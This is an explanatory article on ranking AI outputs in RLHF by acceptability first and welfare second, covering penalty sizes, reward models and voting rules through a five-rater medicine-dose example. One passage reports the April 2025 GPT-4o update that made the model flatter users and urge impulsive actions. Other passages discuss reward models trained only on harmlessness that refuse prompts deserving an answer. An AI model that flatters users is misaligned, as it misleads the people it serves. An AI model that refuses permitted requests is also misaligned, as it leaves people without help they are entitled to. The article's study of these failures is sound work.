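# Ranking AI outputs by acceptability first and welfare second: lexicographic rules and large penalties in human feedback

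## Why would anyone put a large penalty on unacceptable outputs?

Ranking by acceptability first and welfare second is a way of combining many people's judgments about an AI system's outputs. Each person judges whether the system may give an output at all and how good the output is. A developer then ranks every acceptable output above every unacceptable one, and uses quality only to order outputs within each group. The developer can apply this as a strict rule, or can subtract a large fixed number of points from unacceptable outputs so that an ordinary score has much the same effect. No standard method has this name. The parts come from voting theory, economists' utility theory, and the engineering of the scoring models that companies use to train chatbots.

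A large penalty is meant to correct a weakness of plain averaging, which lets an answer's fluency and warmth make up for its danger. If three people in five love an answer and the other two see that it could hurt someone, the answer may still have the highest average.

### How human judgments train a language model

A language model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model of this kind. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied the right name, then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Developers turn such a model into an assistant with several further kinds of training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT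 and is now used alongside other methods, such as training on problems whose answers a program can check.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF in three steps. First, people called *raters* judge the outputs of an AI system. A rater usually sees a prompt with two outputs and picks the better one, though some developers ask for rankings or numerical scores instead.

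Next, the developer trains a *reward model*: a model that learns from human judgments to give each output a number, which later training then maximises. The standard link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry formula. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of output $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to another output $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

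Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. Adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities the same, because they depend only on differences between scores. We therefore cannot tell from pairwise choices alone whether the better of two outputs was acceptable.

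In the last step the developer trains the language model itself to produce outputs with high scores. The model in training is the *policy*, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The model as it stood before this step is the *reference model*, and the developer keeps the policy close to it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the classical objective as

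$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference model. A larger β allows more movement, and when β is large, even a small difference in score can shift a lot of probability from one output to another.

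This process combines many raters' judgments into a single score for each output. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers usually treat disagreement between raters as noise around a shared truth, although the raters may want different things. In that case training amounts to a vote, even if nobody planned one. The paper reproduces a theorem showing that, given unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to assign any score, Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by the chance that a random rater prefers them to a random alternative. This is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. It tends to favour outputs that many people find tolerable over divisive ones. But a comparison doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers one output to another, so a rater who rejects an output because it is dull counts as much as one who rejects it because it could kill someone.

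### Why a weighted sum lets helpfulness pay for harm

Developers saw early on that one answer can be better than another in more than one way. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that the two often conflict. The guidelines for *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of human preferences for safety training, separate them more sharply. Raters had to ignore safety and correctness when they judged helpfulness, so if a user asks for a crime plan, the more detailed and workable answer counts as more helpful. A dangerous answer should therefore earn a high helpfulness score under these instructions, and something other than that score has to rule it out.

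The usual way to bring the two scores back together is a weighted sum,

$$w \cdot \text{helpfulness} + (1-w)\cdot \text{harmlessness},$$

and the experiments in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) still use one. Suppose that *w* is 0.5. An answer with helpfulness 0.9 and harmlessness 0.2 totals 0.55, and beats a plainer answer that scores 0.5 on both. Moving weight towards harmlessness only raises the price of harm. At *w* = 0.25, it takes three points of helpfulness to make good one lost point of harmlessness, and an answer that is helpful enough can still pay. Reward models of the Bradley–Terry kind have no top score, so in principle there is always a helpful enough answer.

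Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, illustrate the problem with two answers whose helpfulness and harmlessness scores add up to the same total. Both are satisfactorily helpful, but one is well past the limit of tolerable harm. Their remedy draws on economic models of need, in which the first slice of bread is worth far more than the tenth. They set a threshold on the harmlessness score, made the reward fall twice as steeply below it, and let gains above it taper off. A small model trained this way, Gemma 2B, won 75% of the untied comparisons on harmlessness against a model trained on the plain sum, and 52% of those on helpfulness. Another language model judged these comparisons, so the figures warrant some caution. The steeper slope also still allows helpfulness to offset harm,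 though it takes more helpfulness to do so.

Raising the penalty much further causes other problems. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) subtracted a graded harm score from the reward, testing seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Training over-optimised harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness at weights of 5 and above, and did the reverse at 0.5 and below. Weights of 1 and 2 improved the model less than the team's own method, which adjusts the weight during training. The highest weights probably failed because the harm score is graded, so a weight of 100 magnifies every small difference in it, including the difference between two perfectly harmless answers.

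Training a model only to avoid harm makes it refuse too much. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained some reward models on harmlessness judgments alone and tested them on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes some that should be refused and others that only look as if they should. On average, these reward models preferred the right response in 98.67% of the cases that call for refusal, but in only 5.76% of the cases that call for an answer. Training one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgments did not solve the problem, since the mixed models often did worse than the specialised ones. All 54 of their reward models were small by current standards, and larger ones may perform better when trained on both.

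A method can also trade one user's safety against another's. In practice, Dai and colleagues constrain the harm score averaged over prompts and outputs, so very safe answers to some people can offset a dangerous answer to someone else. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation" and proposes pursuing helpfulness only when every prompt-response pair is safe.

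*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) filtered a dataset of about 90,000 prompts, each with two answers, for cases in which the answers differed in the severity of harm and the more helpful one was not the safer one. This left 3,552 prompts, roughly 4%. On the other prompts, a weighted sum and a stricter rule would usually agree about which answer is better, so the case for a stricter rule rests on the few per cent where the two may disagree.

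A less lethal version of the problem appeared in April 2025, when an update made the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company initially assessed that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User approval also outweighed a warning in the decision to launch. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the small group of users who tried it liked it. The company began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout finished.

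### Acceptability votes, welfare scores and breaks

A developer can also refuse to trade safety for helpfulness. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes a reward that gives truly unsafe content zero, however helpful it is. But a safe response also earns little if it is unhelpful, so a useless but harmless reply scores close to a dangerous one. The methods that follow put a gap between those two scores.

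Ranking outputs by acceptability first and welfare second requires two judgments from each rater. An *acceptability vote* is a rater's yes or no on whether the system may give an output at all, and a "no" is a *rejection*. A *welfare score* is a number from 0 to 1 for how good the rater finds the output. Dai and colleagues similarly had raters label each answer safe or harmful, against a list of 14 kinds of harm, and separately compare answers for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Raters agreed more often on the separate questions (69.00% for helpfulness, 66.53% for safety) than on a single overall preference (61.65%), which is some evidence that people find the divided task clearer.

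Raters may carry different weights, which sum to 1. The group's score for an output is the weighted mean of the raters' welfare scores, and the output's *rejection share* is the combined weight of the raters who reject it. A developer has to state a rule for turning individual votes into a *collective verdict*, the group's single yes or no on the output. Under that rule, an output might be rejected if even one rater rejects it, or only if a majority do.

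A *lexicographic rule* ranks outputs by acceptability first and uses welfare only to break ties. The name comes from dictionaries, which list "azure" before "baby" because a comes before b, whatever letters follow. Under this rule, an unacceptable output always ranks below an acceptable one, however large the difference in welfare.

Reinforcement learning works on a single number, so a developer who wants this ordering has to express it as a score. A *break*, written *M*, is a finite number of points subtracted for unacceptability so that a single score imitates the lexicographic rule. A *collective break* comes off once, after the collective verdict:

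$$\text{score}(y) = \begin{cases} \text{group's score}(y) & \text{if the collective verdict is yes,}\\ \text{group's score}(y) - M & \text{if it is no.}\end{cases}$$

The developer subtracts a *per-rater break* from the score of each rater who rejects an output, then averages the scores, so the output loses more when a larger share of raters reject it. Unlike a heavy weight on a graded harm score, a collective break doesn't change the order of two acceptable outputs, because it applies to neither of them.

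One objection is that if nothing can compensate for a "no", a mistaken or frivolous "no" does a great deal of damage, whereas a careless welfare score shifts an average only slightly. The method therefore depends on the quality of the votes and of the rule that turns them into a verdict.

### An example with five raters

A parent asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a child. Five equally weighted raters judge three possible answers. Answer A is fluent and reassuring but states a dangerous dose. Answer B is short and correct. Answer C declines to help.

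| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Mean | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fluent, dangerous dose) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.64 | Raters 4 and 5 |
| B (short, correct) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.58 | Nobody |
| C (refusal) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.28 | Rater 1 |

Answer A has the highest mean, so a developer who ranks by the plain average would train the model towards the dangerous dose. Raters 4 and 5 could not have prevented this by marking A more harshly. Even if both had given it zero, its scores would have totalled 2.9, the same as B's, and the two answers would have tied. On a scale from 0 to 1, a rater who foresees a poisoned child can lower the score by only the same few tenths of a point as a rater who is mildly bored. The acceptability vote lets the rater who foresees the poisoning object separately from the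 score.

Rater 1 gave the dangerous answer full marks and rejected the refusal, perhaps believing that a parent with a sick child must be given some help, so a rejection isn't always a demand for more caution. The share of raters rejecting each answer is 0.4 for A, 0 for B and 0.2 for C. Whether A and C are judged unacceptable depends on the rule that turns votes into verdicts.

### Three questions to keep apart

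Whether the rule ranks outputs correctly is a matter of logic and arithmetic. Given the votes, the scores and the size of the break, anyone can work out on paper whether B ranks above A.

A good ranking does not guarantee that the trained model behaves well. Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model with desirable properties as an aggregator may not produce a policy that shares them. The reward model has to estimate scores for outputs no rater saw, and the policy is a distribution that starts from the reference model, so even the lowest-ranked answer may keep some probability of appearing.

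Conitzer and colleagues ask which people judge whether outputs are unacceptable, by what criteria, and how a developer combines their judgments. A formula for the break doesn't answer these questions. In the example, the result depends on raters 4 and 5. If the developer had hired only the other three, nobody would have rejected answer A, and it would have stayed in first place however large the break was.

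## How can acceptability votes and welfare scores be combined into one ranking?

Once every rater has given each answer a yes-or-no vote on acceptability and a welfare score, the developer can settle the group's verdict first and then compare welfare, or subtract a penalty from an answer's average welfare score for each rejection. The two methods can rank different answers first, and a larger penalty doesn't always make them agree.

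### Three rules and their formulas

Suppose that rater *i* has weight $w_i$, gives output *y* the welfare score $u_i(y)$, and casts an acceptability vote $a_i(y)$, which is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The group's score *W* and the rejection share *R* are then

$$W(y)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(y), \qquad R(y)=\sum_i w_i\,\big(1-a_i(y)\big).$$

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study collective consent with almost the same inputs: each voter reports a value for every option and says which options she accepts. The simplest verdict they consider uses a threshold α. In the notation above, the group accepts an output if raters with at least that share of the weight accept it:

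$$V(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } 1-R(y)\ge \alpha,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They prove that only threshold rules judge each option independently of the others, treat all voters alike, treat equally valued options alike, and never drop an option because one more voter accepts it. In their model, a voter accepts an option exactly when its value reaches her personal cut-off, so she can't reject one option and accept another she likes less. Raters of AI outputs might do that if the developer asks them to score quality alone.

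The lexicographic rule ranks *y* above *z* if $V(y)>V(z)$, or if the verdicts are the same and $W(y)>W(z)$. In the same notation, the two breaks give these scores:

$$\text{collective break:}\quad W(y)-M\,\big(1-V(y)\big)$$

$$\text{per-rater break:}\quad \sum_i w_i\Big[u_i(y)-M\,\big(1-a_i(y)\big)\Big] \;=\; W(y)-M\,R(y)$$

Without using an overall verdict or threshold, the per-rater formula deducts *M* points from an output if everyone rejects it, and a fifth of *M* if one of five equally weighted raters does.

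A large enough per-rater break imitates a lexicographic rule that always ranks the output with the smaller rejection share higher and uses welfare only to decide ties. A collective break imitates a different lexicographic rule.

### The five raters again

In the medicine example, two of the five raters reject answer A (the dangerous dose), one rejects answer C (the refusal), and nobody rejects answer B (short and correct). The rules score the answers as follows:

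| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean alone | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.28 | A, B, C |
| Collective break of 1, half must accept | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.28 | A, B, C |
| Collective break of 1, 80% must accept | −0.36 | 0.58 | 0.28 | B, C, A |
| Collective break of 1, everyone must accept | −0.36 | 0.58 | −0.72 | B, A, C |
| Per-rater break of 1 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.08 | B, A, C |
| Per-rater break of 2 | −0.16 | 0.58 | −0.12 | B, C, A |

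The lexicographic rule produces the same orders as the collective break at each threshold.

If acceptance requires only half the raters, all three answers pass and the dangerous one wins. A collective break of a million points wouldn't help, because the developer never subtracts it. A per-rater break puts B first once *M* exceeds 0.15. The ranking therefore depends on where the developer applies the break as well as on its size.

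The size of a per-rater break can also change the order of two outputs that raters have rejected. A leads C by 0.36 points of welfare, but the raters who reject A have 0.2 more total weight than those who reject C, so C overtakes A only when *M* exceeds 1.8. When both outputs have failed, a larger collective break lowers them equally and can't change their order.

Under a collective verdict, a single vote can change the ranking sharply. When 80% must accept, A falls one vote short and comes last, but it would have come first if Rater 4 had accepted it. With a per-rater break of 2, the same change of vote would lift A from −0.16 to 0.24, enough for second place. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2014), in *Choosing by means of approval-preferential voting. The path-revised approval choice*, object to such jumps in rules that apply one criterion after another. They argue that if a gradual shift in the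 votes moves victory from one option to another, the two should tie somewhere along the way. The per-rater break meets this condition because its scores change smoothly as weight moves from one set of opinions to another.

### Voting rules that use approval and preference

Voting theorists have long studied both kinds of judgment. *Approval Voting* (Brams and Fishburn, 1978) defines approval voting as a system in which each voter votes for as many candidates as she likes, without ranking them, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Its example is the 1970 Senate race in New York, which the conservative James Buckley won with 39% while two more liberal candidates, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, got 37% and 24%. According to an estimate it cites, Goodell would have won under approval voting with about 59%, against about 55% for each of the others, because he would have picked up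 votes from both camps.

Approval voting gives B five votes, C four and A three. A very large per-rater break produces the same order, since both methods rank outputs by how many raters reject them. Condorcet, a French theorist of elections, proposed a rule close to approval voting in 1788. Camps and colleagues report that his rule chose the most approved candidate, provided that a majority approved, and used preferences only to break ties.

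Approval votes alone cannot separate two outputs that every rater accepts, even if every rater prefers the same one. Kamwa studies two rules that avoid this weakness in *On Two Voting systems that combine approval and preferences*. Brams and Sanver (2006) introduced both rules in *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference*, where they argue that neither a voter's approvals nor her ranking can be deduced from the other.

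In *preference approval voting*, voters rank all the candidates and mark which ones they approve. The count then goes as follows:

1. If no candidate or only one has the approval of a majority, the most approved candidate wins.
2. If two or more have majority approval, the winner is the one whom a majority prefers to each of the others in that group.
3. If there is no such candidate because the majority preferences run in a circle (*a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, *c* beats *a*), the most approved candidate in the circle wins.

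*Fallback voting* asks less of voters, who rank only the candidates they approve:

1. If a majority ranks the same candidate first, that candidate wins.
2. If not, the count adds second places, then third places, and so on, stopping when at least one candidate has a majority. If several reach one at the same level, the candidate with the largest majority wins.
3. If the rankings run out before anyone has a majority, the most approved candidate wins.

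Brams and Sanver give an example with nine voters in which approval voting and their two rules each elect a different candidate. Four voters rank *a*, *b*, *c* and reject *d*. Three rank *b*, *c* and reject *a* and *d*. Two rank *d*, *a*, *c* and reject *b*. Approval voting elects *c*, whom all nine accept. Fallback voting stops after counting second places and elects *b*, who has seven votes to *a*'s six. Preference approval voting elects *a*, who beats both *b* and *c* by six to three.

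With the five raters, both of Brams and Sanver's rules choose A, the dangerous answer. A majority accepts each of the three answers, and raters 1, 2 and 3 prefer A to either of the others, so A wins under preference approval voting. Fallback voting stops at first places because the same three raters form a majority that ranks A first. The rejections by raters 4 and 5 don't change the result, just as they don't under the lexicographic rule when acceptance by half the raters is enough.

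Under Brams and Sanver's rules, a candidate whom every voter approves can lose. In one of their examples, a candidate approved by four of seven voters beats one approved by all seven. They defend this by arguing that the most approved candidate may just be a bland politician who tries to please everybody, while their winner has a more coherent position. That seems a fair argument about political candidates, but a parent who asks an AI about a dose is well served by a bland, correct answer.

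They also show that accepting a second choice can make a voter's first choice lose. In another seven-voter example, three voters approve only their favourite, and it wins. If they also approve a second candidate they find acceptable, that candidate gains a majority and then beats their favourite. Rater 4 faces the same problem when 80% must accept, because accepting A would knock B out of first place. Raters who understand the rule may therefore reject outputs they find tolerable.

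Swiss referendums work much like the lexicographic rule. When the government answers a popular initiative with a counter-proposal, voters say whether they approve each one and which they prefer. A proposal needs more approvals than disapprovals to pass, and the preferences count only if both pass. The Swiss adopted this procedure at the federal level in 1987. Camps and colleagues describe an extreme case in which 500,001 voters approve both proposals and prefer *a*, while 500,000 approve only *b*. The Swiss procedure chooses *a*, although nearly half the voters reject it and nobody rejects *b*.

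Camps and colleagues' rule uses preferences as indirect evidence about acceptability. Suppose that 75% of voters prefer *b* to *a*, and 65% reject *b*. Together these views imply that *a* is unacceptable too, and the rule gives that argument the strength of its weaker part, 65%. For each option, the rule subtracts the strength of the strongest argument against it from that of the strongest argument for it, whether direct or indirect. The option with the highest result wins. Among the five raters, the results are three votes for B, two for C and one for A, so B wins. The method gives considerable weight to broad acceptance without ignoring preferences, but it is harder to explain to a rater than a threshold.

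Elections usually have to produce a winner even if no candidate has majority approval. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) includes a fallback election with five voters in which three candidates tie for first with two approvals each. If AI outputs were ranked this way, one could win even though most raters had rejected it. The Debian Project, which develops a free operating system, puts a default option such as "further discussion" on its ballots, and this option can win. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be to generate new answers until one passes.

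### Ordering the unacceptable outputs

A reward model has to score the losing outputs as well as the winner. If a single rejection makes an output unacceptable, A and C both fail, and the lexicographic rule orders them by welfare. This ranks A, which gives a dangerous dose, above C, which is a refusal, because A reads better. When B is not in the comparison, the model learns that A is the better answer.

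Fallback voting doesn't help here because voters don't rank the candidates they reject. Brams and Sanver think a rule should not ignore preferences among rejected candidates, though they admit voters may find these hard to give. Camps and colleagues add that ignoring them is unfair to anyone who rejects the winner but considers another option they rejected less bad.

One remedy is to order unacceptable outputs by the share of raters who rejected them. C then ranks above A, because one rater rejected C and two rejected A. But this counts objections without measuring harm. If a second rater had rejected C, the refusal, as useless, A and C would have tied at 0.4, and A would again have ranked above C on welfare.

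Another remedy is to give all of them the same score, as the reward in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* does with its zero for truly unsafe outputs. That reward also counts indirect help, such as a safe alternative, as helpful, so a refusal that told the parent to ring a pharmacist could score higher than C. With a common zero, though, a slightly wrong dose and a lethal one score the same if both count as truly unsafe.

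Ordering by severity avoids this. Each unacceptable output could score

$$-M-s(y),$$

where *s* is a severity rating from 0 to 1 and welfare no longer counts. If *M* is 1 and the raters put the severity of A at 0.9 and that of C at 0.1, A scores −1.9 and C scores −1.1.

Some evidence suggests that a reward model can learn an ordering of this kind. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a model that learned to order responses by how severely they violate a policy. It picked the safer of two candidates far more accurately than the models compared with it. However, it had an advantage in the test because it was the only one with an explicit reward-modelling objective, and two of the three test sets came from the researchers' own method of constructing ordered pairs. The result provides little evidence about whether the model's ordering would match the raters'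 sense of severity.

The definition of severity also needs to cover harm caused by refusing to help. Rater 1 rejects the refusal because it leaves a sick child without help, but the refusal would count as harmless on a scale that covers only dangerous content.

### Do harm and benefit belong on one scale?

A penalty *M* for rejection puts rejections and welfare on a common scale, because *M* is a number of welfare points. The forum post *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF* argues that helpfulness and harm have no common scale. It relies on the philosopher Ruth Chang's distinction between values and choices. Two values are incommensurable if no single scale measures both, but people may still be able to compare choices that involve those values, as long as they specify the respect in which they are comparing them.

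The post's example is a request for instructions to build a bomb. Nobody can say how to weigh a helpfulness score of 3 against a harmfulness score of 2, yet refusing is better for humanity than answering. The post concludes that developers should ask raters which response is better for a single stated aim, such as benefiting humanity, instead of training separate models of helpfulness and harm and then merging their scores.

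One reply to the post is that developers would gladly train on what benefits humanity if they had access to it. A rater's opinion of what benefits humanity is only a substitute, and perhaps not a very reliable one. *Safe RLHF* found that raters agreed less often on an overall preference than on helpfulness and safety judged separately. Someone who accepts the post's premise might do better with the lexicographic rule, which keeps acceptability and welfare separate instead of converting one into the other.

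The usual objection to the premise is that every choice implies an exchange rate, even if nobody writes it down. A developer who ranks the refusal C above the dangerous answer A gives up 0.36 points of mean welfare to lower the rejection share by 0.2. Under the per-rater formula, this means she treats a unanimous rejection as at least as bad as losing 1.8 points of welfare. The lexicographic rule also implies exchange rates, and they are rather odd. If 80% of five raters must accept an output, the first rejection has no effect on its ranking, but no amount of welfare can make up for the second.

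This objection is convincing about any single choice, but one rate may not fit every choice. The same developer might demand 1.8 points when the question is about medicine and 0.3 when it is about a rude joke, and then no single *M* would reproduce her judgments. The dispute is partly empirical, because a developer could collect many choices between outputs and check whether one value of *M* accounts for them. If none does, she can let *M* vary with the kind of question, or give up the common scale and only rank the outputs.

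### Collecting the group's judgment before training

These rules all need several people's judgments of the same output, which ordinary RLHF may not supply. In the basic version that Conitzer and colleagues describe, one rater ranks the responses to each prompt, and the reward model blends different people's opinions about different prompts. If only Rater 1 sees answer A, the training data contain no objection to it.

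Heitzig's *Reinforcement Learning from Collective Human Feedback (RLCHF)* proposes training an assistant on group decisions instead of the individual judgments used in ordinary RLHF. For each prompt in a database, every rater in the group assesses every candidate response. A consensus-oriented voting tool called vodle then turns these assessments into probabilities that express how desirable each response is to the group. The developer trains a *collective preference model* on the results from many prompts and uses it to fine-tune the assistant.

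Conitzer and colleagues describe two stages at which a developer could combine people's judgments. A jury can rank the responses to each prompt, and a voting rule can merge the rankings before the reward model learns from them. Alternatively, a model can learn to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response. The developer then simulates a representative sample of people and combines their predicted ratings into the reward.

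Both designs could accommodate acceptability votes. Jurors could vote on each response and score it, and the developer could apply a break to the results before training. This would be expensive, since the developer would pay five raters to judge each response, while ordinary RLHF might pay for one judgment. Predicted ratings are cheaper in bulk, but the model would have to predict rejections as well as scores. If Rater 5 objects to the dose because she is a pharmacist, and the data records only raters' age and country, the model will probably fail to predict her objection.

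*Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) describes two methods that involve chance and give everyone, including minorities, an equal share of effective power. One automates bargaining over lotteries, and the other lets voters commit to approving a compromise if others do too. Such commitments might well lead all five raters to approve B. But if each rater controlled a fifth of the probability and raters 1, 2 and 3 held out for A, that dangerous answer could still have a 60% chance of being selected. To exclude it, a developer would have to take the collective verdict on acceptability first and hold the lottery only among the answers that pass.

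## How large must a finite break be to keep unacceptable outputs at the bottom?

If the group's score is a mean of welfare scores between 0 and 1, any collective break larger than 1 keeps every unacceptable output below every acceptable one, however many raters there are. A per-rater break has to exceed the number of raters to guarantee that an output with more rejections ranks lower. Both results assume that the raters vote correctly and that the developer knows every score exactly. A developer who only wants a ranking can ignore these bounds and sort the outputs by verdict and then by welfare, but the size of the break, *M*, matters in training because training needs a single number.

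### The bound for a collective break

Take an acceptable output *y* and an unacceptable output *z*. The acceptable one ranks higher exactly when

$$W(y) > W(z) - M, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad M > W(z)-W(y).$$

The right-hand side is at most the range of the group's score, meaning the distance between its highest and lowest possible values. If *M* exceeds that range, *y* always wins. If it doesn't, *z* ties with *y* or beats it when *z* has the highest possible score and *y* has the lowest. So a collective break works for all possible scores exactly when it exceeds the range.

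A mean of numbers between 0 and 1 also lies between 0 and 1, so the range is 1. If the break *M* is exactly 1, an unacceptable output that every rater scores at 1 would tie with an acceptable one that every rater scores at 0. Any break above 1 produces the same ranking, whether it is 1.01 or 1,000.

A smaller break can work for a particular set of outputs. In the medicine example, if everyone must accept an answer, the dangerous answer A leads the correct answer B by only 0.06, so any break larger than 0.06 puts B first. But a dangerous answer to another prompt may have a bigger lead.

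The bound rises with the number of raters if the developer adds up the welfare scores instead of averaging them. Suppose that 25 raters judge two outputs and *M* is 10. The unacceptable output totals 24 and the acceptable one 12. Subtracting *M* leaves the unacceptable output with 14 points, so it still wins. A sum of 25 scores can range from 0 to 25, so *M* has to exceed 25. A break of 10 is safe with nine raters, so a developer who tests the rule on a small panel may not notice the problem until the panel grows.

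If welfare has no upper limit, no finite break is large enough. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems with a Single Upper-Level Variable* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) gives an example from optimisation in which a penalty replaces a constraint. Breaking the constraint by one unit allows an unlimited gain, which outweighs any penalty. A developer can avoid this by passing welfare through the logistic function, which maps the scores to between 0 and 1 without changing their order.

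They also give an example in which the original problem has no solution but the version with a penalty does. Similarly, when every available output is unacceptable, the score with a break still ranks one of them first, so the developer has to check whether the top-ranked output was judged acceptable.

### Why a per-rater break depends on the number of raters

If *n* raters have equal weight, each rejection lowers an output's score, $W - M R$, by *M*/*n*.

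Suppose that fewer raters reject *y* than *z*. Their rejection shares then differ by at least 1/*n*, while the welfare of *z* can exceed that of *y* by at most 1. It follows that

$$\text{score}(y)-\text{score}(z) \;=\; W(y)-W(z)+M\big(R(z)-R(y)\big)\;\ge\; -1+\frac{M}{n}.$$

This is positive whenever *M* is larger than *n*. If *M* is *n* or less, the guarantee fails. For example, if every rater accepts *y* but scores it 0, and every rater scores *z* at 1 but one rejects it, then *y* scores 0 overall and *z* scores 1 − *M*/*n*, which is at least 0, so *z* does not rank below *y*. If the welfare scale has a different range, *M* must exceed *n* times that range.

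The counterexample includes a strange rater, who rejects an output she thinks perfect and accepts one she thinks worthless. The personal cut-offs that Dong and colleagues assume would rule her out. Excluding her lowers the bound by only one point, to *n* − 1, because the rater who rejects *z* and accepts *y* must then prefer *y*, but each of the others can still prefer *z* by a full point.

| Smallest value that *M* must exceed | 5 raters | 25 raters | 1,000 raters |
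|---|---|---|---|
| Collective break, mean of welfare | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Collective break, sum of welfare | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Per-rater break, mean or sum | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |

Switching from means to sums doesn't change how large a per-rater break must be, because it multiplies the welfare scores and the breaks by the same number.

No fixed per-rater break works for every group size, because averaging divides the penalty for each rejection by the number of raters. With *M* = 10, one rejection lowers an output's average score by 2 points if there are five raters, 0.4 if there are 25, and 0.01 if there are 1,000. Suppose only one rater notices the dangerous dose in answer A, and A keeps its lead of 0.06 over B as the group grows. Her rejection keeps A out of first place in groups of up to 166 raters, but A wins in any larger group.

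A developer could let *M* grow with the size of the group, for instance by subtracting 1.1 points from the mean for every rejection. That preserves the order, but an output that all 1,000 raters reject loses 1,100 points.

She could also settle for a weaker guarantee. If she only wants outputs rejected by at least a fifth of the raters to rank below outputs that nobody rejects, any *M* above 5 is enough for a group of any size, because a fifth of *M* is then more than 1. In general, protecting a share *r* of the raters takes a break larger than 1/*r*. The break needed to protect a fixed number of objectors therefore grows with the size of the group. If only five pharmacists among 1,000 raters recognise a lethal dose, the break has to exceed 200.

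### Unequal weights

When raters have different weights, *M* has to exceed 1 divided by the smallest possible nonzero difference between two outputs' rejection shares. This difference can be smaller than the smallest weight, because different people may reject the two outputs. Suppose that three raters have weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. If the first rater rejects *z* and the second rejects *y*, the rejection shares differ by only 0.01, so *M* has to exceed 100 to guarantee that *z* ranks lower. Dividing 1 by the smallest weight would give a break of only a little over 3.

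The proof for equal weights still works if we replace 1/*n* with δ, the smallest gap between two different rejection shares that the weights allow. The bound is then

$$M > \frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The required break can be enormous even for a small panel. Ten raters can form 1,024 different groups of objectors, including the empty group. If no two groups have the same total weight, their shares are 1,024 different numbers between 0 and 1, and at least two of them lie within 1/1,023 of each other. The break must then exceed 1,023. For 25 raters, it must exceed 33 million.

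Few developers will care whether an output with a rejection share of 0.34 ranks below one with 0.33. If they round the weights to multiples of 0.05, any two different shares are at least 0.05 apart, so any break above 20 is enough.

### When no single number can reproduce the order

A collective break works because the verdict has only two values. The scores form one band for acceptable outputs and another for unacceptable ones, and *M* only has to keep the bands from overlapping. The developer can just as easily represent any consistent ranking of a finite list of outputs by giving 1 to the worst, 2 to the next, and so on.

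But suppose acceptability is a matter of degree. Each output has a safety level *s* and a welfare score *w*, both anywhere from 0 to 1. The developer ranks outputs lexicographically, so welfare counts only when two outputs have exactly the same safety level. Debreu (1954) proved in *Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function* that no assignment of real numbers to outputs can reproduce this kind of order.

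The proof starts from the assumption that some function *f*(*s*, *w*) reproduces the lexicographic ranking. At any safety level *s*, the output with welfare 1 beats the output with welfare 0, so *f*(*s*, 1) is larger than *f*(*s*, 0), and there is an interval between them. At any higher safety level *t*, even the worst output beats the best one at *s*, so *f*(*t*, 0) is larger than *f*(*s*, 1), and the interval for *t* lies entirely above the interval for *s*. Every safety level therefore has its own interval on the number line, and no two intervals overlap.

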